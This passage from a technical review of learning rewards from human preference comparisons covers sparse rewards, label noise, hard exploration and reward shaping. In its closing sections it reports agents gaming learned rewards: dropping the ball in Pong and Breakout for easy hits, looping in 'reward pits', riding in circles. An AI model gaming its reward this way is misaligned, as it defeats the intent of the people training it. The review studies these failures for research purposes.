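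Chen and colleagues give questions with a single correct answer as an example of a task with very uneven preferences. On such questions, comparing two closely matched replies helps only if they differ in some useful way. Comparing two equally wrong answers, for example, reveals nothing about the right one.

### Rare events and few relevant features

Researchers also call a reward sparse when it depends on only a few of the features a person could look at, which is a different problem from having few reward events. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, studied this second kind of sparsity with imaginary mushrooms that have six features, such as colour and smell, each with three possible values. The true reward depended on all six features, three of them, or only one.

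Even if only smell matters, two random mushrooms differ in smell about two-thirds of the time, so most comparisons can have a winner. But the two mushrooms usually also differ in colour, shape and other ways, and the label doesn't show which difference determined the winner.

Peng and colleagues therefore asked people which features they preferred and which ones had mattered. If a person mentions only smell, the program treats the other features as irrelevant, swaps their values between the two mushrooms and keeps the label. When a pair differs in all six features and only one matters, one answer produces 31 extra labelled pairs. It produces seven if three features matter and none if all six do. This fits the finding that the advantage over plain comparisons was largest when only one feature mattered.

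A study with 36 people showed the same pattern, and those who described their reasons did not take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons. But the method assumes that a program can list the relevant features and edit them separately, which is difficult for video. The experiments also involved single choices, with no sequence of actions to assign credit to. Asking for reasons would help little when events are rare, because most pairs are ties and the labeller has no preference to explain.

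### Do longer clips help?

A longer clip is more likely to contain an event. If 1% of clips contain an event and events are independent, about 9.6% of clips ten times as long will contain one. The share of pairs with a winner then rises from 2% to 17%, so 6,800 labels yield about 1,180 preferences instead of 135.

Longer clips provide more information per label but not per frame, because labellers have to watch ten times as much video for each comparison. With the same total footage, they could compare only 680 pairs of long clips and would produce about 118 preferences, slightly fewer than with short clips. Each preference would also be harder to interpret, because the event could be anywhere in 250 steps instead of 25.

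Which of these matters depends on how the labeller spends their time. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips of one to two seconds nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons are significantly more helpful. Short clips are therefore clearly better than single states. With much longer clips, viewing takes up a larger share of the labeller's time.

*SP3O* (2026), which trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model, analyses how long clips should be when the total number of frames is fixed. With very short clips, the labeller has to guess how promising the final state is, and those guesses contain errors that more data won't remove. Very long clips leave too few comparisons, so the estimates become noisy. The best length balances these two problems.

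Experiments have found that clip length has fairly small effects. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several labellers with different goals, used 300 queries per labeller and clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Longer clips improved the results, but the method also worked with short ones. Knox and colleagues tried seven lengths from 1 to 20 steps with error-free synthetic labels and found no significant effect on their preferred model of human choice. They suspect that longer clips make credit harder to assign but show more combinations of events.

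*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du and Mannor, 2025) studies a related case where the agent gets feedback after each segment of an episode. Dividing the episode into more segments reduced the reward lost during learning at an exponential rate when the feedback was a yes-or-no judgement, but made no significant difference when it was the segment's total reward. This favours short segments when each answer contains little information, although every extra segment needs its own judgement. The feedback in this study was on single segments, not comparisons between them.

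### Marking or skipping ties

Labellers could also be allowed to leave a pair undecided. The main evidence on this comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced six simulated labellers for testing reward learning on robot tasks.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks a winner according to the true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
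| Mistake | Like Oracle, but wrong 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

"Enough" and "nearly the same" both depend on a threshold, which is a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, which uses a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle, even though Oracle is never wrong.

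*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported scores for the same robot. PEBBLE is one of the methods from *B-Pref*. RIME extends it by filtering out doubtful labels, and MRN extends it by adjusting the reward model to help the policy learn.

| Method | Oracle | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 |
| RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 |
| MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 |

Marking or skipping ties helped PEBBLE and RIME, but not MRN, on average over five runs. The standard deviations range from 33 to 298, so the evidence for a benefit is suggestive at best.

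All four tasks in *B-Pref* have dense rewards, meaning that almost every step earns something, and the paper leaves sparse rewards to future work. Marking ties could help much more on a sparse task. Oracle chooses the second clip whenever the first doesn't earn more. This hardly matters with dense rewards, because exact ties are rare. In the example with $q = 0.01$, Oracle's rule would turn all 6,665 ties into arbitrary preferences. Skipping those pairs would remove the false preferences but still leave only 135 true ones.

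The number of ties can also be a misleading measure of how much the reward model can learn. Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing which pairs to show, using 2,000 queries on Quadruped. Choosing the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain produced more ties than the other methods, and higher returns. A tie can correct a model that wrongly predicted a winner, so it may be more informative than a preference the model could already predict. In Atari, however, Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random.

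### Filtering out mistakes

Assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time gives little protection against errors. Lee and colleagues tested an equivalent adjustment, label smoothing, and found only marginal gains. RIME is designed to identify the wrong labels.

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so RIME trains the reward model on labels that are plausible given its current predictions. It excludes labels that disagree too strongly with those predictions and reverses those to which the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. Before the first labels arrive, it trains the reward model to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so that the model isn't untrained when they do.

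The next table shows results with 30% of the labels reversed. The first two rows are returns, and the last two are success rates in per cent.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with label smoothing | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 425 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| Hammer | 9 | 4 | 59 |

These large improvements depend on having many labels. RIME's success rate on Button Press was 80% with 20,000 labels but 39% with 10,000. When only 10% of the labels were reversed, it reached 99.9% with 10,000.

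Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the hopper learned to do repeated backflips with RIME. Some of the disagreements may have been reasonable differences of opinion about what a good backflip looks like.

A filter of this kind would probably struggle on a sparse task. A reward model trained mostly on ties predicts 0.5 for nearly every pair of clips. A correct label preferring a clip with a reward event then disagrees with the prediction as much as a wrong label preferring one of two empty clips, so the filter can't use the size of the disagreement to tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels are hard to identify early in training, when the model has been trained on little data.

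Two later methods use extra information to find the mistakes. *TREND* (2025) uses a few expert demonstrations to clean up labels from a vision-language model. TriTrust, introduced in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), keeps track of who gave each label and learns a trust value between −1 and 1 for every labeller. It mostly ignores a person's labels if their value is near zero and reverses them if it is negative.

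Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on Sweep Into, a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. One of the four simulated labellers always gave the wrong answer. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME roughly half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. The differences were smaller when that labeller answered at random instead. TriTrust needs reliable labellers to outnumber those who are always wrong. In a simpler simulation where three of the four labellers were always wrong, it learned the opposite of the true reward every time.

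Hosseini and colleagues describe Sweep Into as a task with sparse success. But their simulated labellers follow *B-Pref*, where the labels for this task come from a dense reward that also measures partial progress. So most pairs probably had a winner, and the result gives little evidence of how TriTrust would handle labels that are mostly ties.

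## Why does hard exploration defeat it even when the labels are perfect?

Even perfect labels can't help if the recordings contain no behavior worth preferring, and on a hard-exploration task the training loop can keep producing such recordings.

### The circle

People can label only what the policy does, and the policy is trained with a reward model learned from those labels. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the agent, halfway through training, happens on a very good state that nobody has labelled. The reward model can score any state, but its score for this one is arbitrary. By then the policy has usually found a fairly good state that people have labelled favourably, so the new state probably scores lower. Training then steers the policy away from the new state, so labellers see no more clips of it and the score stays wrong.

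In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent only has to visit a good state once to observe its reward. When the reward is learned from human feedback, the visit also has to appear in a clip that someone compares, and the label has to change the reward model enough to change the policy.

The two methods also differ before the agent has found any reward. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward Domains* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) points out that if every reward so far is zero, an ordinary agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and keeps acting at random. This is a poor way to search, but it keeps a small, steady chance of success. A learned reward is rarely constant in this way. Its scores vary arbitrarily in states that no label covers, and a policy that follows them may stop trying the actions that lead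 to the goal.

### Ten correct choices in a row

DERAIL is a set of small tasks, each of which tests one ability of algorithms that learn from human data. In Branching, the exploration task, the agent makes ten choices between two actions, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end. Only the full correct sequence earns a reward.

An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ episodes. Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps. The table shows how many successes to expect in that time if the agent keeps choosing at random, both for this path and for one twice as long.

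| Correct choices needed | One success in | Episodes in 500,000 steps | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 50,000 | 49 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 25,000 | 0.02 |

With 20 choices, about 98% of runs would never reach the goal.

If labellers see 1% of the episodes, which is more than they saw in the Atari experiments, they will see an average of about 0.5 of the 49 successes expected from random play. Freire and colleagues note that the agent has to find the goal several times before the learned reward changes much. Successes can also become rarer as training makes play less random. If training on an arbitrary reward lowers the probability of just one of the ten correct choices from 50% to 5%, the expected number of successes falls from 49 to 5.

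The experiment used error-free synthetic labels, but preference learning still scored lower on Branching than the algorithms that learned from demonstrations. Those algorithms had a large advantage, since they received as many steps of perfect play as the preference learner had steps of training and only had to copy a path that the preference learner had to find by exploring.

Another task, InitShift, reverses the result. The agent chooses between two outcomes worth +1 and −1, but the expert giving the demonstrations starts somewhere else and heads for an outcome worth +2 that the agent can't reach. The expert always takes the same action, which is the wrong one from the agent's starting point. Algorithms that learned a reward for actions from these demonstrations did worse than random. Preference learning was the only method of learning from human data that succeeded, because it compares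 behaviors that are possible for the agent itself.

### Three attempts to break the circle

Freire and colleagues suspected that the policy settles too early and the clips then become too similar. Some evidence for this came from a task where the agent must find the centre of a grid while ignoring irrelevant random numbers in its input. The average result was better with 50 such numbers than with 5 or 500. A moderate amount of noise seems to have kept the agent's behaviour varied, while a lot of noise hid the true reward.

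They then tried three changes to the algorithm, each with 15 runs per task.

| Change | Where it helped | Where it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Train the policy more slowly | Branching (modestly), the noisy grid | Less consistent than random actions across the set |
| Take a random action 10% of the time when recording clips | Branching, the noisy grid, a task of comparing two sums | Nowhere clearly |
| Add a bonus for behaviour that is rare among the compared clips | The same three tasks | Following a curve, and walking to a goal on a large grid |

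The bonus probably hurt on the last two tasks because there was too much to explore, and the agent kept finding unfamiliar states unrelated to the goal. Random actions were the safest change, but they do little to help an agent find a long path. If a policy has learned all ten correct choices and takes a random action 10% of the time, it still completes the path in about 60% of episodes. If it has learned none of them, its chance stays at roughly one in 1,024.

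### Is this harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

In theory, hard exploration need not defeat learning from human feedback. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) places an interface between an ordinary learning algorithm and the labellers. The interface keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. For each attempt that needs a reward, it checks whether those functions roughly agree, and returns the agreed value if they do. Otherwise, labellers compare the attempt with a fixed reference attempt several times, and the interface converts the share of comparisons the attempt wins into a reward.

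This breaks the circle, because an unfamiliar attempt goes to the labellers instead of receiving an arbitrary score. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent then needs no more practice than it would with the true reward. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, one standard algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return after about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes in either case. People don't have to judge every episode, and the number of comparisons they make depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurately it has to be learned.

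The proof relies on the demanding assumptions that labellers make errors according to a known formula and answer independently each time they see the same pair. With the Bradley-Terry formula, its bound on the number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Chen and colleagues later found a way around this weakness in the theory.

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect labels can make the best policy impossible to identify, because error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. Suppose one action always leads to a middling outcome and another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. The right choice depends on how far apart the three outcomes are. These distances matter only when outcomes involve chance. In a deterministic task such as Branching, it is enough to know which complete attempt is best.

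The theory is less encouraging for developers who want to learn the whole reward before training the policy. Wang and colleagues note that, unless these developers already have good recordings, collecting the examples is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that an agent that explores without a reward, and must then be ready for any reward, needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves a higher minimum, $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$, for tasks whose rules can change from step to step. This is $S$ times as many episodes as ordinary reinforcement learning needs, or a thousand times as many on a task with 1,000 states.

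The same 2026 paper shows that the extra factor largely disappears when high accuracy is required and the reward comes from a limited list of candidates. Knowing roughly what people might want therefore greatly reduces the exploration needed.

A task can require little human effort even when it requires a lot of exploration. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2022) let an agent explore first and then ask a person whether selected actions are good or bad. The number of questions doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is, as long as the person's answers are correct clearly more than half the time.

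These results suggest that the exploration problem in preference learning comes mostly from reinforcement learning itself. The usual training loop makes it worse by treating arbitrary scores as if they were measured.

### Measuring how hard the exploration is

A task can be long or have a late reward without being hard to explore. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a number that predicts difficulty better than length or reward delay. They listed every state of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari, the Procgen games and a set of small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps.

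In 104 of these tasks, an agent can play perfectly by choosing at each step the action that would turn out best if it played at random from then on. PPO, trained on the true reward, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon extends this idea. Consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, continues each one with $m$ random playouts, and then takes the first action of the best sequence. It repeats this at every step of the episode. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, it uses

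$$T^2A^k m = T^2A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

steps in total. Here $H$ no longer means the length of the episode. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

Branching has the same structure as the worst example that Laidlaw and colleagues give. After a correct first choice, random play gets the other nine right once in 512 attempts, so the algorithm needs about 512 playouts to detect that the first choice was correct. With $k = 1$, this gives $H = 1 + \log_2 512 = 10$, the full length of the path. Ignoring smaller factors, the algorithm needs about 100,000 steps for a path of 10 and 420 million for a path of 20.

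Now suppose that every correct choice earns a point. The first choice affects the reward immediately, and the effective horizon falls to a small number that barely depends on the length of the path. It stays small even if the agent receives all its points at the end, because random playouts that start with a correct choice still have higher totals. A reward can therefore come late without making exploration hard, as long as partial success earns part of it.

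The measure had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case formula based on task length and the number of actions. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed at all. It predicted how much shaping would help less well, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

The effective horizon also depends on the policy the agent starts with. If a pretrained policy makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it completes the last nine choices in 39% of attempts. Two or three playouts are then roughly enough, and the effective horizon of Branching falls from 10 to about 2.4. Laidlaw and colleagues tested pretrained policies on 82 tasks and found that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in training time.

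All of this concerns agents that explore at random. Branching has only 21 states, and an algorithm that keeps a list of them and seeks out the unfamiliar ones needs at most about 420 steps, according to a standard bound that Laidlaw and colleagues quote. Deliberate exploration has also worked on much larger tasks. Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that random network distillation, which rewards an agent for seeing unfamiliar things, reached about 11,000 points with the true reward in Montezuma's Revenge, where the original DQN never scored above zero. But the same method does badly when the scene contains irrelevant moving objects or the agent has to retrace its steps.

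Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the task's states, and Laidlaw and colleagues studied it only in deterministic tasks with the true reward. Labellers who reward partial progress, as they did in Enduro, may make a task easier to explore than it would be with the true reward.

### What the remedies assume

Every remedy brings in something that the basic loop lacks, and each works only where its assumption holds.

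| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Someone can already do the task from the agent's starting point |
| Unsupervised pretraining | Visiting varied states leads to the ones that matter |
| Suboptimal data | Random behaviour earns close to the lowest possible reward |
| Uncertainty bonuses | The agent's models disagree about the states that are worth visiting |
| Preferred attempts as a guide | Some attempts get visibly further than others |

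Demonstrations add the missing states to the agent's experience and to the clips that people compare. They also give people a reason to prefer one clip where they would otherwise see a tie, such as when one shows an expert picking up a key and the other shows the agent wandering. This explains why demonstrations helped more in some Atari games than in others. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents without demonstrations produced no clips that were useful to compare. In Pong, random play already wins the occasional point, so demonstrations added little. They couldn't help with tunnelling in Breakout either, because the tester never did it.

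Unsupervised pretraining needs no expert. In PEBBLE, the agent first seeks out varied states before anyone labels anything, so the first clips show a wider range of behaviour. Kong and Yang describe this approach as similar to the first phase of their own method. Lower bounds on reward-free exploration suggest that the approach will need much more exploration as the number of states grows, because most of the states the agent visits will be irrelevant to the task.

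In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) instead train the reward model on bad behaviour first. They record 50,000 steps of random actions and label them all with the lowest possible reward. After this training, the agent practises briefly so that people's first comparisons don't cover the same random behaviour. Adding this procedure to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never significantly harmed it.

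The method may help exploration indirectly, because if familiar behaviour scores low, an unfamiliar state is more likely to score higher. On a task like Branching, however, it risks teaching the reward model that the goal is worthless. Fifty thousand random steps make 5,000 episodes, and about five would reach the goal. Later comparisons would have to correct what the model learned from those five.

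Uncertainty bonuses address this circular problem most directly. RUNE trains several reward models and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree. The models usually give an unlabelled state different arbitrary scores, so the agent has a reason to visit it and the labellers get to see it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to uncertainty about how the environment behaves and how much reward lies further ahead. Its agent simulates possible courses of action and picks one with a high predicted return, high uncertainty or both. Once the labels run out, it stops seeking uncertainty and follows its learned policy.

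They tested this on ten Meta-World tasks with synthetic labels. The table shows percentage success rates averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises the score.

| Task | UBP2 | The same method without uncertainty | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 |
| Open a drawer | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 |
| Hammer a nail | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
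| Average of all ten tasks | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 |

The gains are largest on the harder tasks. Nabail and colleagues compared the full method, which averaged 76.1, with versions that each lacked one component. The average fell to 75.5 without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, to 69.8 without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment, and to 69.3 without the method's way of choosing which clips to compare. This suggests that much of the benefit came from learning how the environment works. But the choice of clips also uses uncertainty about the reward, so that uncertainty may still matter. Results on individual tasks also varied a lot between runs.

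Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, doubt that bonuses for reward uncertainty are enough on long tasks. Their method, LOPE, has no reward model. Instead, a person compares new attempts with a collection of preferred ones and updates the collection. Each training round first improves the policy on the environment's own reward, then moves it towards visiting the same states as the preferred attempts. The collection works like a set of demonstrations by the agent itself, and it improves as the agent gets further.

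Wang, Wu and colleagues report that LOPE learned faster than competing methods on several hard-exploration tasks. LOPE also uses the environment's reward, so this result doesn't show how well learning from preferences alone would work. The method also depends on people recognising partial progress. In Branching, a labeller who judges only by the final reward would have no preference between an attempt that fails at the second choice and one that fails at the ninth.

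### When a language model's replies all score alike

A language model explores by writing different replies to the same prompt. Suppose it writes a good reply, worth 1, with probability $p$ and otherwise a bad one, worth 0. Its expected reward is $p$. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, and raising the score of the good reply a little increases the expected reward at the rate

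$$p(1-p)$$

which is also the variance of the reward. If developers instead show the model the good reply and train it to copy it, which is called supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding rate for the log-probability is $1-p$.

| Chance of a good reply | Pull from reinforcement learning | Pull from supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.999 |

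Reinforcement learning therefore has the least effect where the model most needs to improve, which is where supervised fine-tuning has its largest effect. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the reinforcement learning result. If a model's likely replies to a prompt all score about the same, the gradient for that prompt is almost zero, however low the score is.

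"Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models" searched seven text datasets for prompts on which a model's outputs all earn nearly the same reward, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many such prompts. In one of them, the task was to describe a table in a sentence, but before fine-tuning the model often just continued the text. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts much less than on others, whereas supervised fine-tuning affected the two groups more evenly.

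Poor exploration could also explain that result, since a model that never happens to write a good reply can't learn from it. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough answers to calculate the exact gradient, which in effect let the agent try every answer at every step. When pretraining had made the right answer very unlikely, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached it quickly. Finding the right answer is therefore not enough if the model gives it almost no probability.

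A short round of supervised fine-tuning helped, but higher learning rates and more random sampling did not. On a dataset of questions about stories, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual training steps, let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning. This is the same remedy as demonstrations in Atari. A few examples may be enough because they only have to make good replies possible. However, the experiments used small models and did not use rewards learned from human feedback.

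A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extends the argument to reward models. Developers usually judge these by accuracy, the share of pairs they put in the right order. The paper proves that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the replies that the policy is likely to write. For example, a reward model that uses most of its range to separate gibberish from fluent text would help improve a policy that still writes gibberish, but would do little for one that never does.

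The minimum training time in the proof is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times as long. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward with higher variance sometimes led to better results than the true reward. Whether a reward model is good enough therefore depends partly on the policy it trains.

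Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves can help with this. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, in which each round uses replies from the latest model. Better replies make the next comparisons more informative, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. The number of comparisons needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting model covers the desired replies. The number is proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$ if all comparisons come from the starting model. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, leaving out constant factors, these are about $5C$ and $10{,}000C$.

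This is consistent with DERAIL, even though learning from the policy's own behaviour caused the trouble there, because the two cases differ in the first batch. The proof by Kim and colleagues requires each batch to be larger than a threshold that depends on $C$, so that even the first one contains some information about the desired replies. Above that threshold, each round improves the next. A preference learner on Branching that has never reached the goal is still below the threshold, and more rounds of comparisons between dead ends won't change that.

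## When do misleading intermediate states trap the agent?

A misleading intermediate state looks like progress but draws the agent away from the goal. Feedback that favours this state can make the agent stop there, even when it could reach the goal without much exploration. One way to test a task for such states is to consider whether an agent would reach the goal if it always moved to whichever neighbouring state looked better to the labeller.

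In a straight corridor, an agent closer to the exit also has fewer steps left. In a maze, an agent can stand against a wall two cells from the exit when the only way round takes ten steps, four leading away from the exit and then six leading back. A labeller who judges by distance will prefer this agent to one that has started on the correct route, but a labeller who counts the steps remaining along the route will prefer the second agent, so the feedback will favour the correct route. Whether a state is misleading therefore depends on how people judge as well as on the task.

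### A loop worth more than the goal

Even the corridor becomes a trap if people reward progress carelessly. Suppose a goal worth 10 lies six steps away and ends the episode. The labeller gives the agent 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back.

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Step back and forth for 100 steps | 50 |
| Step back and forth for 94 steps, then walk to the goal | 47 + 16 = 63 |

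A positive reward cycle is a series of steps that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier studies often encountered such cycles when agents treated people's feedback as a reward to maximise.

Discounting later rewards makes walking to the goal the better choice only if the discount factor is below about 0.96 per step. At 0.99, the value Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari, going back and forth forever earns a discounted return of about 50, while walking to the goal earns about 15.

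What happens after the agent reaches the goal matters more. If it goes straight back to the start and play continues, it can reach the goal 16 times in 100 steps and earn 260, so the loop is no longer the better choice. Hiding the ends of episodes, as both early Atari studies did, can therefore remove this kind of trap as well as the problem of the arbitrary offset.

The offset also explains why comparisons may not reveal the trap. Suppose every step goes either towards the goal or away from it. For a clip of $n$ steps with $k$ towards the goal, a labeller who ignores retreats gives a score of $k$, and one who subtracts them gives $2k - n$. Both labellers rank equally long clips in the same order, although only the first labeller's scores reward the loop. If the agent can also stand still, the comparisons differ. The first labeller prefers a clip of stepping back and forth to a clip of standing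 still, while the second rates them equally.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Researchers encountered this problem long before they began learning rewards from comparisons. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

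*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gave the standard solution, the safe form of shaping mentioned earlier. It adds $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, where the rating $\Phi$ is called a potential. In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. Without discounting, a step forward then earns 1 and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth earns nothing, and walking to the goal still earns 16, even if the agent dawdles first.

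Adding $F$ lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action doesn't change. With a discount of 0.99, the first step forward gives a bonus of 1.05 and the step back gives −0.94. The discounted bonuses total 6 for both an endless loop and a direct walk, so the two differ only in the reward for reaching the goal.

A smaller penalty for retreating may not be enough. If each step back is penalized by 0.5, looping for 100 steps yields a total reward of 25, still more than walking straight to the goal. In this example, the penalty must be at least 0.68 to make looping no better than the direct walk, and only a penalty of 1 works for episodes of any length.

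Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can be harmless, but that depends on the task.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy. In the maze, with potential still based on straight-line distance, the correct route loses 4 points before it gains 6 and reaches the exit. Its total is 12, against 0 for staying at the wall, but a clip of only its first four steps looks worse than a clip of standing still. A better potential would count the steps left along the route. Klassen describes a similar idea from the original experiments, in which an agent had to collect numbered flags in order and its potential rose with each flag. Designing such a potential requires knowing the order of the subgoals in advance.

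### Where labellers' shaping helped and where it hurt

People who compare clips often shape the reward, even though they don't calculate potentials. In the early Atari and robot studies, this shaping sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

| Task | What labellers favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | Any progress towards passing another car | Better than A3C trained on the true reward |
| Ant | Standing upright, ahead of moving right | Better than synthetic labels |
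| BeamRider | Not reported; shaping is the researchers' likely explanation | Better than synthetic labels |
| Pong and Breakout | Hitting the ball, ahead of scoring | The agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Avoiding death | The agent became passive |
| Hard-exploration games | Clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction | "Reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour |

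The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their labellers help explain the successes. For Enduro, they asked labellers to favour passing cars and to count being passed as bad. An agent therefore gains little by letting a car pass and then overtaking it again, much as in the corridor with a penalty for retreating.

The ant could in principle have collected its bonus for staying upright by standing still. But if both ants in a pair were upright, labellers were instructed to prefer the one moving faster to the right. Walking upright therefore ranked above standing upright, and the agent could do the task without giving up the bonus. The simulator's reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the labellers' preference.

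In Pong and Breakout, the best play doesn't produce the most hits. A winning shot in Pong ends the rally. In Breakout, a ball that tunnels behind the wall scores many points without touching the paddle, so a preference for hits works against tunnelling. Hitting the ball was the first item in the earlier study's instructions for Breakout, but its instructions for Pong covered only getting the ball past a paddle. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their labellers the same way, so the preference for hits in Pong was probably the labellers' own idea.

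An agent can be trapped without a loop, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose that a jump leads to a key worth 10, a beginner dies in 95% of attempts, and the labels teach the reward model to subtract 1 for each death. An attempt then earns $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 1 = -0.45$ on average, which is worse than standing still. Without the penalty, it would earn 0.5. Even with the penalty, the jump would be worth attempting if the agent survived more than one time in eleven, but an agent that stands still gets no practice. The 2017 instructions for Atari labellers described a clip showing a death as definitely bad, so labellers who penalized deaths may have been following the instructions rather than their own preferences.

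The reward pits probably arise because exploring a place is valuable only the first time. A labeller who sees the agent heading for an unfamiliar corner may reasonably approve. But the reward model receives only four consecutive frames, which don't show whether the agent has been there before, so it gives repeat visits the same score as the first.

New comparisons could correct this, and they did correct some loopholes that appeared when the researchers froze the reward model. But in the runs with human labels, people labelled new clips only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps of play. An agent can become very consistent in that time, and if nearly all its clips show the same behaviour, the labellers have no better behaviour to choose.

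The two groups seem to differ in whether some other behaviour can collect more of the labellers' bonus than the intended behaviour. If none can, the bonus is harmless, because the intended policy earns both the most true reward and the most bonus. Potential-based shaping guarantees this by giving every behaviour the same total bonus from a given start. The bonus for keeping the ant upright meets the condition without that guarantee, whereas the bonuses for hits in Pong and safety in Montezuma's Revenge violate it.

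This explanation fits the cases, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits six rows after seeing the results. Also, nobody measured how much shaping the BeamRider labels contained.

### What are people judging?

The label "A is better" could mean several things. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This amounts to asking them to compare the total reward within each clip, as the standard formula assumes.

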